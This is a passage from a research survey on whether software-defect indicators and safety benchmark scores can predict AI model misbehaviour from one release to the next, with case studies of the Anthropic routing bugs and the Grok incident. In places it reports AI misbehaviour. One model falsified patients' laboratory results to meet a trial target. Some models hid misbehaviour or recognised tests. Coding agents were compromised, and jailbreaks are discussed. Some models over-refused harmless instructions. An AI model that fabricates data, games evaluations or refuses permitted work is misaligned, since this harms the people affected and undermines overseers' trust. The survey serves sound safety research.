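| 3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, test A activates only neuron 1, so coverage is 25%. Test B activates neuron 2, which raises coverage to 50%. A tester following the logic of code coverage would next look for inputs that activate neurons 3 and 4. But with a threshold of 0.2, the same two tests cover 75% of the neurons.

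The analogy with code is weaker here because a line of code either runs or does not, while a neuron's output is a number and someone has to decide how large it must be to count as covered. In eight networks that Harel-Canada and colleagues later examined, the same images covered an average of 86% of neurons at a threshold of 0, 23% at 0.2 and about 1% at 0.75.

Other researchers soon proposed refinements. One divides each neuron's range of outputs during training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) also describes a family of measures based on MC/DC, a strict form of code coverage. These measures check, for instance, whether changing the sign of one neuron's output can by itself change the sign of another's in the next layer.

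All of these measures are worth pursuing only if higher coverage helps testers find more faults. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this directly. They started with sets of 100 images and altered them using two standard attack algorithms, which make small changes to an image so that the network makes an error. They added a term to the algorithms that rewarded more even activity across neurons, which usually raised coverage. This produced 2,095 test sets with different levels of coverage. They measured each set's defect detection rate as the share of its altered images that the network got wrong.

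Of 64 correlations between coverage and defect detection, calculated for different combinations of network, attack and threshold, only 2 were both strong and positive, and 33 were negative. Two simple networks for reading handwritten digits had very similar designs, but with one of the attacks and a threshold of 0.2, the correlation was −0.23 in one and 0.76 in the other. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

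The case against coverage is probably weaker than the negative results suggest. An attack that must also even out neuron activity may succeed less often because its two goals conflict. The average success rate fell from 65% to 35% as the researchers increased the weight on even activity. This shows that maximising coverage is a poor way to generate tests, but it is weaker evidence about whether coverage is informative for tests chosen for other reasons. A "defect" here is also a successful attack on an image, which is very different from a model misbehaving during ordinary use.

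Other researchers reached similar conclusions. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributed earlier successes of coverage-guided testing to the search for adversarial inputs, not to the coverage itself. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, used a coverage-guided tool to generate tests and retrained networks on them. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), coverage rose but the networks' quality did not, and an ordinary attack algorithm worked better than the tool.

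In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed a replacement called NLC, which has no threshold. It measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary across the tests and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues objected in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (2026) that NLC is not a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in one neuron, the variance is 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger set includes both original tests.

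Yuan and colleagues tried to keep the NLC score from falling by ignoring any test that would lower it, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the tester runs +10 and −10 first, the score stays at 100 because +5 and −5 are ignored. If the tester runs +5 and −5 first, the score starts at 25 and ends at 62.5. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

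Most of this research used image classifiers, but in *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested coverage measures, including NLC, on language models such as BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. To check whether coverage responds to errors or just to unfamiliar inputs, they compared inputs that cause mistakes with inputs that contain harmless noise. The inputs that cause mistakes added only 0.32% more coverage. Using coverage to guide test generation increased the number of successful adversarial inputs by less than 5%.

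Coverage did better as a measure of variety. It rose with the diversity of the tests in 26 of 33 configurations, and with the number of categories they included in 30 of 33. A tester might use it to notice that a thousand test questions are much alike, although reading a sample would take less effort. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) also reports that coverage differs between ordinary requests and jailbreaks (requests designed to defeat a model's safety training). That difference might help detect attacks while a model is in use, but it does not predict how often jailbreaks will succeed against the next release.

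Even if coverage tracked faults well, it would be hard to compare across releases, because it describes a set of tests on one model and the neurons change from one release to the next. If coverage rises from 60% to 70%, the developer learns something about how varied the tests are for the new model, but not whether the model will misbehave more often.

### The software around the model

Software signals look much more promising for the ordinary software in a release. Sculley and colleagues estimated that a mature machine learning system might be at most 5% machine learning code, with the rest mainly moving data in and out. They also warned about configuration files, which can be longer than the code and get less testing, and about old experimental code that nobody has removed. They cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete code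 of this kind behaved unexpectedly.

This software has files, a version history and repairs that programmers can trace. Because developers change it often, the most suitable method may be just-in-time defect prediction, which scores each change instead of each file. *Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction via Bi-modal Change Representation Learning* (2024) lists typical signals, including the number of lines added, the number of subsystems modified and the programmer's experience. The method assumes that future changes that cause defects will resemble past ones that did.

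Bugs in the software that runs a model can noticeably change the model's behaviour. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the problem to three such bugs.

From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. On 29 August, a routine change to how requests were spread across servers unintentionally sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

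A separate configuration mistake on 25 August occasionally caused models to insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious errors in code. The third bug came from a rewrite of the code that chooses each token, the piece of text a model produces at each step. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024 because the system sometimes discarded the most probable token. In late August 2025 they removed it, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips.

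These faults were all localised, and Anthropic fixed each by changing or reverting specific code. The routing defect existed from 5 August, but the change on 29 August made its triggering condition up to 20 times more common.

It is less clear that a software metric would have given warning. Anthropic describes the 29 August change as routine, so a predictor based on the size of a change might well not have flagged it. The deployments of 25 and 26 August and the 29 August change look like a burst of changes, but Anthropic does not report how many equally busy weeks passed without trouble.

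Anthropic normally tests its models with benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups of users, but its evaluations also missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. User complaints, a lagging indicator, led to the investigation. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change. A dated log of every change, compared automatically with complaints, might have shortened the search. Anthropic reported worse answers but no dangerous ones. However, a similar routing error could send requests past a safety filter.

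### Instructions behave like code and like training data

System instructions are harder to classify, because programmers store and edit them like code but their effect depends on the network. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler on the social platform X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports the company's statement that an update to code upstream of the chatbot had added deprecated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot.

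xAI looked for the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changes. Willison (2025) quotes the result. The company blamed three passages, which told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending people, to match the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep the post's author engaged. xAI said that these had led Grok to follow the lead of earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused. The company then removed the deprecated code and restructured the system.

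Engineers could find and remove this fault, as they could an ordinary software bug. But the three passages came to only a few sentences, so the change would have scored as trivial on any measure of code churn. A reviewer who had never seen Grok respond to the passages might also have thought the instruction to match a post's tone was harmless.

The instructions may explain only part of Grok's behavior. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had separately told Grok over the preceding holiday weekend not to avoid politically incorrect claims. On 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*). Both accounts could be true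 if the instructions brought out a tendency that the model already had. In that case, the same instructions might do little harm in another model, and a developer would need to retest old instructions with every new model.

### Which signals carry over

The table applies these findings to the main signals from software engineering. The evidence for surrounding code is mostly indirect, because researchers tested these predictors mainly on operating systems, browsers and other general software. The verdicts for surrounding code therefore depend on how similar code written to run AI models is to general software.

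| Software signal | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Past defects in the same unit | Carries over | The unit becomes a kind of misbehaviour, and its last observed rate is the previous-rate baseline |
| Code churn | Surrounding code only | Training changes nearly every weight, so there is no heavily changed part to inspect |
| Change bursts | Surrounding code only | They require many separate changes to identifiable components |
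| Code length and complexity | Surrounding code only | The network runs the same code whether it behaves well or badly |
| Tracing a repair to the change that caused it | Surrounding code only | It worked for Anthropic's bugs, but the last training step alters nearly every weight |
| Test coverage, as neuron coverage | Fails | It responds to unfamiliar inputs much more than to errors |
| Distance between weights | Fails for separately trained models; untested for successive fine-tunes | Networks with distant weights can behave identically |
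| Amount of new training data | Untested | Models trained on identical data can still differ, but large additions might raise the overall risk |
| Size of an instruction change | Untested | Grok is one case in which a few sentences had a large effect |
| Organisational structure | Untested | It does not depend on localised faults, but its value for predicting misbehaviour is unknown |

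## How to test whether an indicator predicts anything

The amount of new training data and the size of an instruction change are still untested as predictors of misbehaviour. To test either fairly, the developer must measure it before anyone knows the outcome and use it to forecast something specific enough to be proved wrong, such as the share of responses in the two weeks after launch that a given grader labels as harassment. The forecast must be more accurate than the previous-rate baseline. The same method must also beat that baseline on the next release, using no data from that release to build the method.

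One successful test of an indicator is not enough, as medical forecasting shows. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, performed in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted an average death rate of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. It ranked patients by risk about equally well throughout that decade. An indicator of safety defects could likewise keep ranking behaviours correctly long after its predicted rates had become useless.

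### Chan's proposal and what followed

Alan Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), a post for the research organisation GovAI, proposes a formal test in which a developer runs one set of evaluations on a model and then predicts the results of another set without running it. In Chan's main example, a regulator writes the second set, describes it to the developer, and asks whether the model will succeed at each task. The developer makes its predictions in a monitored environment where it can't run the tests. If its predictions are little better than chance, the regulator might require more testing or block the release.

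Chan puts chance performance at about 50% for yes-or-no questions, but that is right only if about half the answers are yes. He also suggests a better standard, comparing the developer with an independent control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and training compute. Like the previous-rate baseline, this comparison shows how much the developer's special knowledge adds.

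Chan is unsure that the exercise is worthwhile, since a developer might learn more by running more tests. *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, a forerunner he cites, doubts that skill at predicting behaviour on other tasks would carry over to predicting the behaviour people fear most. The outcome predicted in his exercise is also a test result, whereas a leading indicator has to predict what happens in use.

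Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, wrote over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would significantly increase a failure such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They tested forecasters on datasets and stronger models that they had kept out of the training data. Only about 22% of the answers were yes, so a forecaster who always said no would be right about 78% of the time. Language models that read only the question and a sample of the data did poorly, ranking a randomly chosen yes above a randomly chosen no between 48% and 65% of the time. A small statistical model reached 80% on the same measure by combining an AI auditor's reading of the data with how often each failure had appeared in earlier fine-tuning. The researchers measured failures using multiple-choice questions after fine-tuning on 1,000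 examples, conditions very different from a full model release.

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations. When a model could see the exact test questions, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with its behaviour. Asking it about "capable AI agents in general" instead gave 0.28, and the average measured behaviour of other models gave 0.53. Without these comparisons, 0.24 might look like evidence of a little self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar use the average of other models to separate shared behaviour from individual behaviour, not as a baseline to beat, but it could serve as one when a release has a new tool with no previous rate, provided that other models already have a similar tool.

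Forecasters also tend to expect change where there is none. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) had language models forecast the progress of training runs from the results so far. When the best result never improved again, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted a gain in 81% of its answers and Claude Opus 5 in 85%.

### Few releases and many behaviours

Four releases give only three transitions from one release to the next. If a rate is equally likely to rise or fall each time, random guessing will predict all three directions correctly with probability (1/2)³, or 12.5%. That probability falls to 6.25% for four transitions and 3.1% for five, so an indicator with a perfect record needs five transitions, or six releases, to get below the customary 5% threshold. An indicator that has been wrong once needs eight transitions.

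Even this is optimistic if rates have a trend. If a certain misbehaviour becomes rarer in 70% of releases, someone who always predicts a fall has a 17% chance of being right five times in a row. It takes nine transitions to bring the chance of an unbroken run below 5%.

Pooling many kinds of misbehaviour gives more rises and falls to predict (60 for twenty behaviours over three transitions between models), but they are not independent. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for four successive OpenAI models, in which harassment, hate, extremism and sexual content involving minors all rose, then fell, then rose again. The chance of guessing all 12 of these changes correctly would be one in 4,096 if they were independent coin tosses, but one in eight if the four categories always moved together.

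A standard formula shows how much evidence remains. If being right about one behaviour has correlation *ρ* with being right about another, then *n* behaviours are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.3, twenty behaviours are worth 3.0. Fifty are worth 3.2, and no number of behaviours can be worth more than 3.3.

Capability scores overlap in a similar way. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid half of each model's known benchmark scores and predicted them from all the models' remaining scores. For 74 of 84 models, the typical error was below 15%. Misbehaviour rates may overlap less, but a developer should still assume some overlap and treat each transition as one result. The developer should then count the transitions on which the signal beat the baseline across all behaviours combined.

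Pooling behaviours also inflates correlations. If one behaviour occurs about 300 times per 100,000 responses and another about 3 times, any forecast that predicts a higher rate for the first will correlate strongly with the outcome. The previous release's rates already show which behaviour is more common.

### Most alarms about rare defects are false

Suppose one release in ten has a serious defect, and an indicator has 80% sensitivity (it raises an alarm for 80% of defective releases) and 80% specificity (it stays silent for 80% of sound ones). Out of 100 releases, this gives:

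| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious defect | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No serious defect | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Only 8 of the 26 alarms (about 31%) are correct. The indicator's overall accuracy is 80%, lower than the 90% a developer would get by always predicting no defect.

The alarm is still informative, because an alarm raises the probability of a defect from 10% to 31% and the absence of one lowers it to 2.7%. An alarm may well justify another week of testing, but it would be a poor reason to cancel a release automatically. At the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be almost 98% for 80% of alarms to be correct.

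Monitoring more behaviours makes the problem of false alarms worse. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) relates this problem to medical screening and shows that false alarms come to outnumber true ones as the population under surveillance grows and the number of real targets does not. A developer that applies the same alarm to fifty behaviours, one of which has a serious defect, should expect about ten false alarms and 0.8 true ones.

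A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but will then miss more defects. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), which concerns abrupt shifts in natural systems, recommends plotting this trade-off for every threshold to see whether the data can support a useful alarm. A developer probably won't have enough releases to measure the trade-off well. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that testing a prediction model takes at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. If one release in ten is defective, that requires at least 1,000 releases.

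### Three ways to score a forecast

A developer can score a forecast by its direction, by its multiplicative error or by its likelihood. Multiplicative error is the factor separating the forecast from the outcome, so forecasting 20 or 80 when the true figure is 40 is an error of 2 either way. Likelihood is the probability that the forecast gave to the counts the developer then observed. For a rare behaviour that the developer expected *f* times and observed *k* times, the penalty compared with a perfect forecast is approximately

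*f* − *k* + *k* ln(*k*/*f*).

In a hypothetical example, one release makes up a source in 300 of every 100,000 responses and deletes a file without permission in 4. In the next release, these counts rise to 330 and 12.

| Forecast | Made-up sources | Deleted files | Correct directions | Average multiplicative error | Likelihood penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A | 600 | 40 | 2 of 2 | 2.58 | 86.3 |
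| Signal B | 220 | 10 | 1 of 2 | 1.35 | 24.0 |
| Previous-rate baseline | 300 | 4 | 0 of 2 | 2.05 | 6.6 |

Each forecast is best on one score. Signal A predicts both directions correctly but greatly overestimates the increases. Signal B is closest on average, although it wrongly predicts fewer made-up sources. The baseline has the best likelihood, although it does not predict the tripling of deleted files. Made-up sources account for 23.8 of signal B's 24.0 penalty, because an error of 1.5 on a common behaviour is much harder to attribute to luck than an error of 3 on a rare one.

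Multiplicative error gives rare behaviours the same weight as common ones, which is useful if the rare ones are the most harmful. But it is unreliable for tiny counts, since 1 occurrence and 3 may differ only by chance. It is also infinite if the count is zero, so analysts commonly add half an occurrence to every count.

Likelihood scoring accounts properly for chance, and forecasters get the best expected score by giving their honest estimates. But it penalises overestimates more than underestimates by the same factor. If 40 cases occur, forecasting 80 lowers the score by 12.3, while forecasting 20 lowers it by 7.7. For safety, underestimates should usually carry the larger penalty. Chan notes that underestimating a danger may do more harm, but also that penalising underestimates more heavily would encourage forecasters to exaggerate. It seems better to score forecasts neutrally and account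 for the extra harm of a missed danger when setting the release threshold.

For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower scores are better. In Chen and colleagues' test, 22% of the answers were yes, so always forecasting 22% would score 0.172. Their statistical model scored 0.134. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals, ranked the questions almost as well as the statistical model but scored 0.206, worse than the constant forecast. A safety team could use its ranking to decide which datasets to inspect first, but should not rely on its percentages as probabilities.

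### Registering the forecast

These scores can disagree, so a developer who chooses one after seeing the results can usually find a favourable one. *Evaluating software defect prediction performance* (Li, Lessmann and Baesens, 2019) found that the measured predictive power of software defect predictors also depended heavily on the metric and the testing procedure.

The remedy is to register the forecast by depositing a dated copy where the developer can't alter it. The copy should contain the numbers, the signal, the grader's instructions, the observation period, the baseline and the main score. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) proposes a light two-step version and notes that registration is not common practice in the field. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for one OpenAI model and revised them after its launch but before looking at the outcomes.

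Registration also guards against choosing the signal after seeing the failure. If a developer examines 20 worthless signals over three transitions, each has a one in eight chance of a perfect record, so the chance that at least one looks perfect is 93%. Looking only at failures makes this worse. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) simulated systems that collapsed by chance and found that common warning statistics gave false positives at an elevated rate. After an incident, investigators can almost always find something unusual in the weeks before it. They should treat that finding as a hypothesis, check how often it preceded uneventful releases, and then register a forecast for the next release.

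Another form of hindsight is using conditions that nobody knew before launch. With the old traffic, the developer of the coding assistant that deletes backups would have forecast 1 failure per 100,000 conversations for the new release. The actual figure was 4, because requests to free up disk space had become more common. Rerunning the forecast with the new traffic would give exactly 4. This can help explain why the original forecast failed, but only the original counts as a prediction. The developer should therefore save the traffic sample, instructions and tool settings along with the forecast.

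### When the grader makes the same mistake twice

Using the same grader for the forecast and the outcome makes them comparable, but it can also hide an error in both. Suppose two successive releases each misbehave in 100 of every 100,000 responses. The grader detects 80 of these cases in the old release but only 40 in the new one, where the misbehaviour is subtler. The developer tests the new release before launch and forecasts 40 cases per 100,000 responses, and the grader finds 40 after launch. The forecast looks perfect, and the developer wrongly concludes that misbehaviour has halved.

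The best remedy is to keep the original grader but have people, or an independently built grader, relabel a sample without knowing which release each response came from. A purely random sample would contain too few defects, so the developer should oversample suspicious responses and correct for this in the estimate. People also make mistakes. Van Calster and colleagues describe seven expert radiologists who looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52. Since a forecast can't be more trustworthy than the labels used to check it, a developer should publish how often its graders disagree.

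### Training against the indicator

An indicator can stop predicting defects because a developer tries to improve it, as may have happened with code complexity at Microsoft. Reducing complexity may have removed a real cause of faults, but a model's answer to a test question is only a symptom of an underlying tendency, and training can change the answer without changing the tendency.

Chen and colleagues warn that repeated safety training can overfit to the tests that found the problem, and may teach a model to hide its misbehaviour. Their own results show that improvement can be limited to the measure chosen. They used their forecasting signals to remove suspect examples from a set of training conversations. On the kind of multiple-choice questions the forecaster had learned to predict, this method did best or tied for best on all four models. But in an automated audit of one model's conversations,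 the benefit was within the margin of error. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This sometimes improved the models' predictions, but it also changed the behaviour they were predicting.

Selecting a candidate by its reading has a similar but milder effect. If a developer has ten equally safe candidates and releases the one with the lowest reading, that reading will be too low by about 1.5 times the typical measurement error, even though nobody trained on the test.

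The best way to protect an indicator is to divide the test prompts at random and seal one part, so that it isn't used to train the model or choose between candidates. If the model improves on the open prompts but not on the sealed ones, the open prompts no longer measure what they used to. Each time the developer sees the sealed results, it learns something it could optimise for, so later releases need fresh prompts. *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, a forum proposal related to Chan's, would require new prompts for every attempt. If a model recognises the whole type of prompt as a test, sealed prompts of the same type won't reveal this.

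### Alarms that prevent their own outcome

Suppose the developer in the earlier example investigates all 26 alarms and repairs the 8 real defects before launch. None of those 26 releases then fails, but 2 of the 74 releases without an alarm do. Comparing alarms with failures would make an alarm look like a sign of safety, even though the alarms led the developer to 8 real defects.

Hospitals face the same difficulty. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta et al., 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure holds, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk. Models that prompt more effective treatment can therefore appear less accurate.

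Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning some hospitals or teams to use the model and others not to. For minor misbehaviour, a developer could similarly delay a repair for a small random group of users, but it can't knowingly expose people to a serious defect. For serious defects, the best remedy is to keep a copy of the unrepaired candidate and measure its misbehaviour in a closed environment, on the kind of conversations users would have had. The developer should also record what it changed in response to the alarm, and forecast separately what would happen with and without the repair. It can check the forecast for the repaired version in real use. It can check the forecast for the unrepaired version only in the closed environment, so the accuracy of that check depends on how closely the environment matches real use.

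Acting on a forecast can also make it come true. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that gives certain transplant patients less than a 10% chance of surviving severe lung failure. Doctors therefore withhold an artificial lung, more of these patients die, and the next version of the model predicts that none will survive. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model can harm patients in this way and still rank their risks well. In AI development, the more likely cause is uneven searching. If a safety team searches hardest for the behaviours an indicator flagged, it will find more of them, whether or not the indicator was right. The team needs to search equally hard for behaviours the indicator did not flag, at least in the sample used to score the forecast.

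## Safety test scores from one release to the next

Developers already have four possible leading indicators: the candidate's score on a fixed set of safety tests, the last release's score, the candidate's general capability, and its release date. According to *Silent Updates* (2026), six of nine AI providers publish safety comparisons between versions. Researchers have measured how these scores change from release to release, but it is harder to test whether the scores predict failures in use.

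### How a safety score is made

A safety benchmark is a list of prompts, many of them requests for something harmful, with a procedure for grading the responses. A tester sends each prompt to the model, a grader labels each response safe or unsafe, and the score is either the share labeled safe or the share labeled unsafe. When the prompts are attacks, researchers call the unsafe share the attack success rate. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) explains that some benchmarks come with their own grader, while some testers use a general-purpose one such as Meta's Llama Guard, which also names the type of risk.

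*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models as the controller of a simulated robot that looks after hospital patients. Each model received the same description of the room and of the robot's 11 skills, followed by one of 270 harmful instructions, such as giving patient A the medication labelled for patient B. The model then either refused or produced a plan of action. Another model, GPT-5.4, graded every response against the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The violation rate is the share of responses that broke at least one principle.

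Two releases' scores are comparable only if the prompts, grader and settings stay the same. The settings include the system instructions, the tools, whether the model reasons before answering, and how many attempts it gets. Small changes can have large effects. When Nakao and Takemoto added two short reminders to behave responsibly, the average violation rate of the 17 least safe models fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%, but one of them, MedGemma 4B, went from refusing 7.0% of harmless instructions to refusing 96.3%.

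Scores also depend on how the grader defines harm. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that counting every response except a refusal as a successful attack made the success rate two to three times too high. The number of attempts can also change the result. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracked the security of code written by successive models. It found a significant improvement in Google's newest model when each model had 50 attempts at a task, but not when each had one.

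Google's cloud service offers a name that always points to its latest stable Gemini model, so a tester who uses that name twice may test two different models.

### Newer models are safer on average

Nakao and Takemoto tested 72 models and found violation rates from 6.3% to 98.1%. Newer models generally had lower rates. The rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.61 overall, −0.40 among the 26 proprietary models and −0.46 among the 46 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

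These correlations are less useful for prediction than they may sound. If dates and rates both roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.40 means that the newer of two randomly chosen proprietary models is the safer one about 64% of the time. A developer also wants to know about the next release in its own model family, and the trend differed between families. Violation rates fell consistently with release date in the Claude and GPT families, but the fall was weaker or less steady in others, such as Gemini and Qwen.

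Nakao and Takemoto fitted an equation to 45 open-weight models that predicts a model's violation rate from its size and release date. Both variables improved the predictions, but predicted and actual rates still typically differed by about 15 percentage points. They did not check whether the violation rate of a model's predecessor would have been a better predictor. They also compared 14 medical models with the general-purpose models they were based on. The medical models came later, so release date alone would suggest that they were safer, but only seven had lower violation rates than their base models.

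A lower violation rate may also reflect greater general caution. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each harmful instruction as a harmless one and measured how often the models refused it. Across all 72 models, the refusal rate for harmless instructions was almost uncorrelated with the violation rate. Among the seven Claude models, however, the correlation was −0.89, so versions with fewer violations tended to refuse harmless instructions more often. Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third of them.

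### Successive releases in the same family

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared two generations of four model families. Twenty-six professional red teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, wrote 726 prompts asking for help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half were text only, and half combined text with an image. Both generations received the same prompts, and people rated each response from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"), producing 82,256 ratings.

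The attack success rates closely match the share of ratings above 1, so even a "mildly harmful" answer counts as a successful attack. The last column below gives the success rates, calculated from the published counts, if only answers rated "moderately harmful" or worse count.

| Older and newer model | Attack success rate | Ratings of moderately harmful or worse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 15.2% → 12.7% |
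| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5.7% → 8.2% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 53.4% → 43.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 30.9% → 26.9% |

Ford and colleagues describe the increases for GPT and Claude as "alignment drift". For GPT, that conclusion depends entirely on counting mildly harmful answers as harmful. Under the stricter definition, GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o, and the share of extremely harmful ratings fell from 5.2% for GPT-4o to 1.4% for GPT-5.

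The drop in stock refusals, such as "I can't help with that", may explain much of this. They accounted for 63% of GPT-4o's ratings and 0.4% of GPT-5's. Raters have nothing to object to in a stock refusal, but a longer answer can contain something mildly harmful even if it is mostly careful.

The raters also changed. Seventeen people rated the first generation and 12 rated the second, apparently with no overlap, and raters disagreed most often about whether a response was a 1 or a 2. A slightly stricter second group could therefore have raised the attack success rate, although that would not easily explain why Qwen's rate fell. Having the second group rate some of the older responses would help separate changes in the models from changes in the raters.

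Scores from the previous generation still predicted the ranking of the new models perfectly. Claude was the safest family in both generations, followed by GPT, Qwen and Pixtral. The scores predicted the actual rates less accurately, with an average error of 7.5 percentage points.

The two safest families got worse and the two least safe got better, which suggests a simple alternative to the previous-rate baseline. Moving each old rate a fifth of the way towards the four-family average would have reduced the average error to 3.9 points. But this rule comes from the same results, so it would need testing on another generation.

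Other comparisons also give mixed results. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) puts models under pressure to meet a target. In one scenario, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25. Across 40 scenarios, each with two versions of the instructions, the rate of this misconduct fell from one release to the next in five model families and rose in four. Each model had only about 80 runs, so some of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

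*V³AST-Bench* (2026), which tests the safety of coding agents, shows much clearer improvement. It runs successive models four times on each of the same combinations of task and supporting software. Claude Opus 4.6 was compromised at least once in 403 of 719 combinations (56%), and Opus 4.8 in 183 (25%). For two versions of Qwen, the figure fell from 86% to 48%. GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better than GPT-5.5 on the combinations where both were vulnerable.

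The prediction that the newer model is safer was therefore right for two of four model families in Ford and colleagues' comparison, five of nine in Li and colleagues', and all three in *V³AST-Bench*. These tests measure different behaviours in different models, so there is no reason to expect scores to move in the same direction on all of them. Safety can differ even between specialised versions of one model. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 optimised for long reasoning was less safe than the ordinary version on several measures.

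Comparing only the first and last releases can also hide a setback in between. The study of Google's Gemma models found attack success rates of 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. It repeated the test only three times per model, but Gemma 3 was the worst every time. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* found that the security of code from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot models also worsened relative to its functionality before improving.

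The Gemma researchers used an algorithm to search for new attacks on each model instead of using a fixed list. Attacks that produced harmful content from one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. A fixed benchmark keeps scores comparable, but a list of attacks that worked on the last release may make the next one look safer than it is. Testers could run the old list and also search for new attacks, spending the same effort on each release.

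### Do safety scores just measure capability?

If more capable models almost always score better on a safety test, an improved score may only show that the new model is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated this using 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers first gave each model a capability score based on 12 benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then found the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. A model's capability score is its total under those weights. The score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their results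 on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing despite attempts to defeat safety training | −0.31 |
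| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

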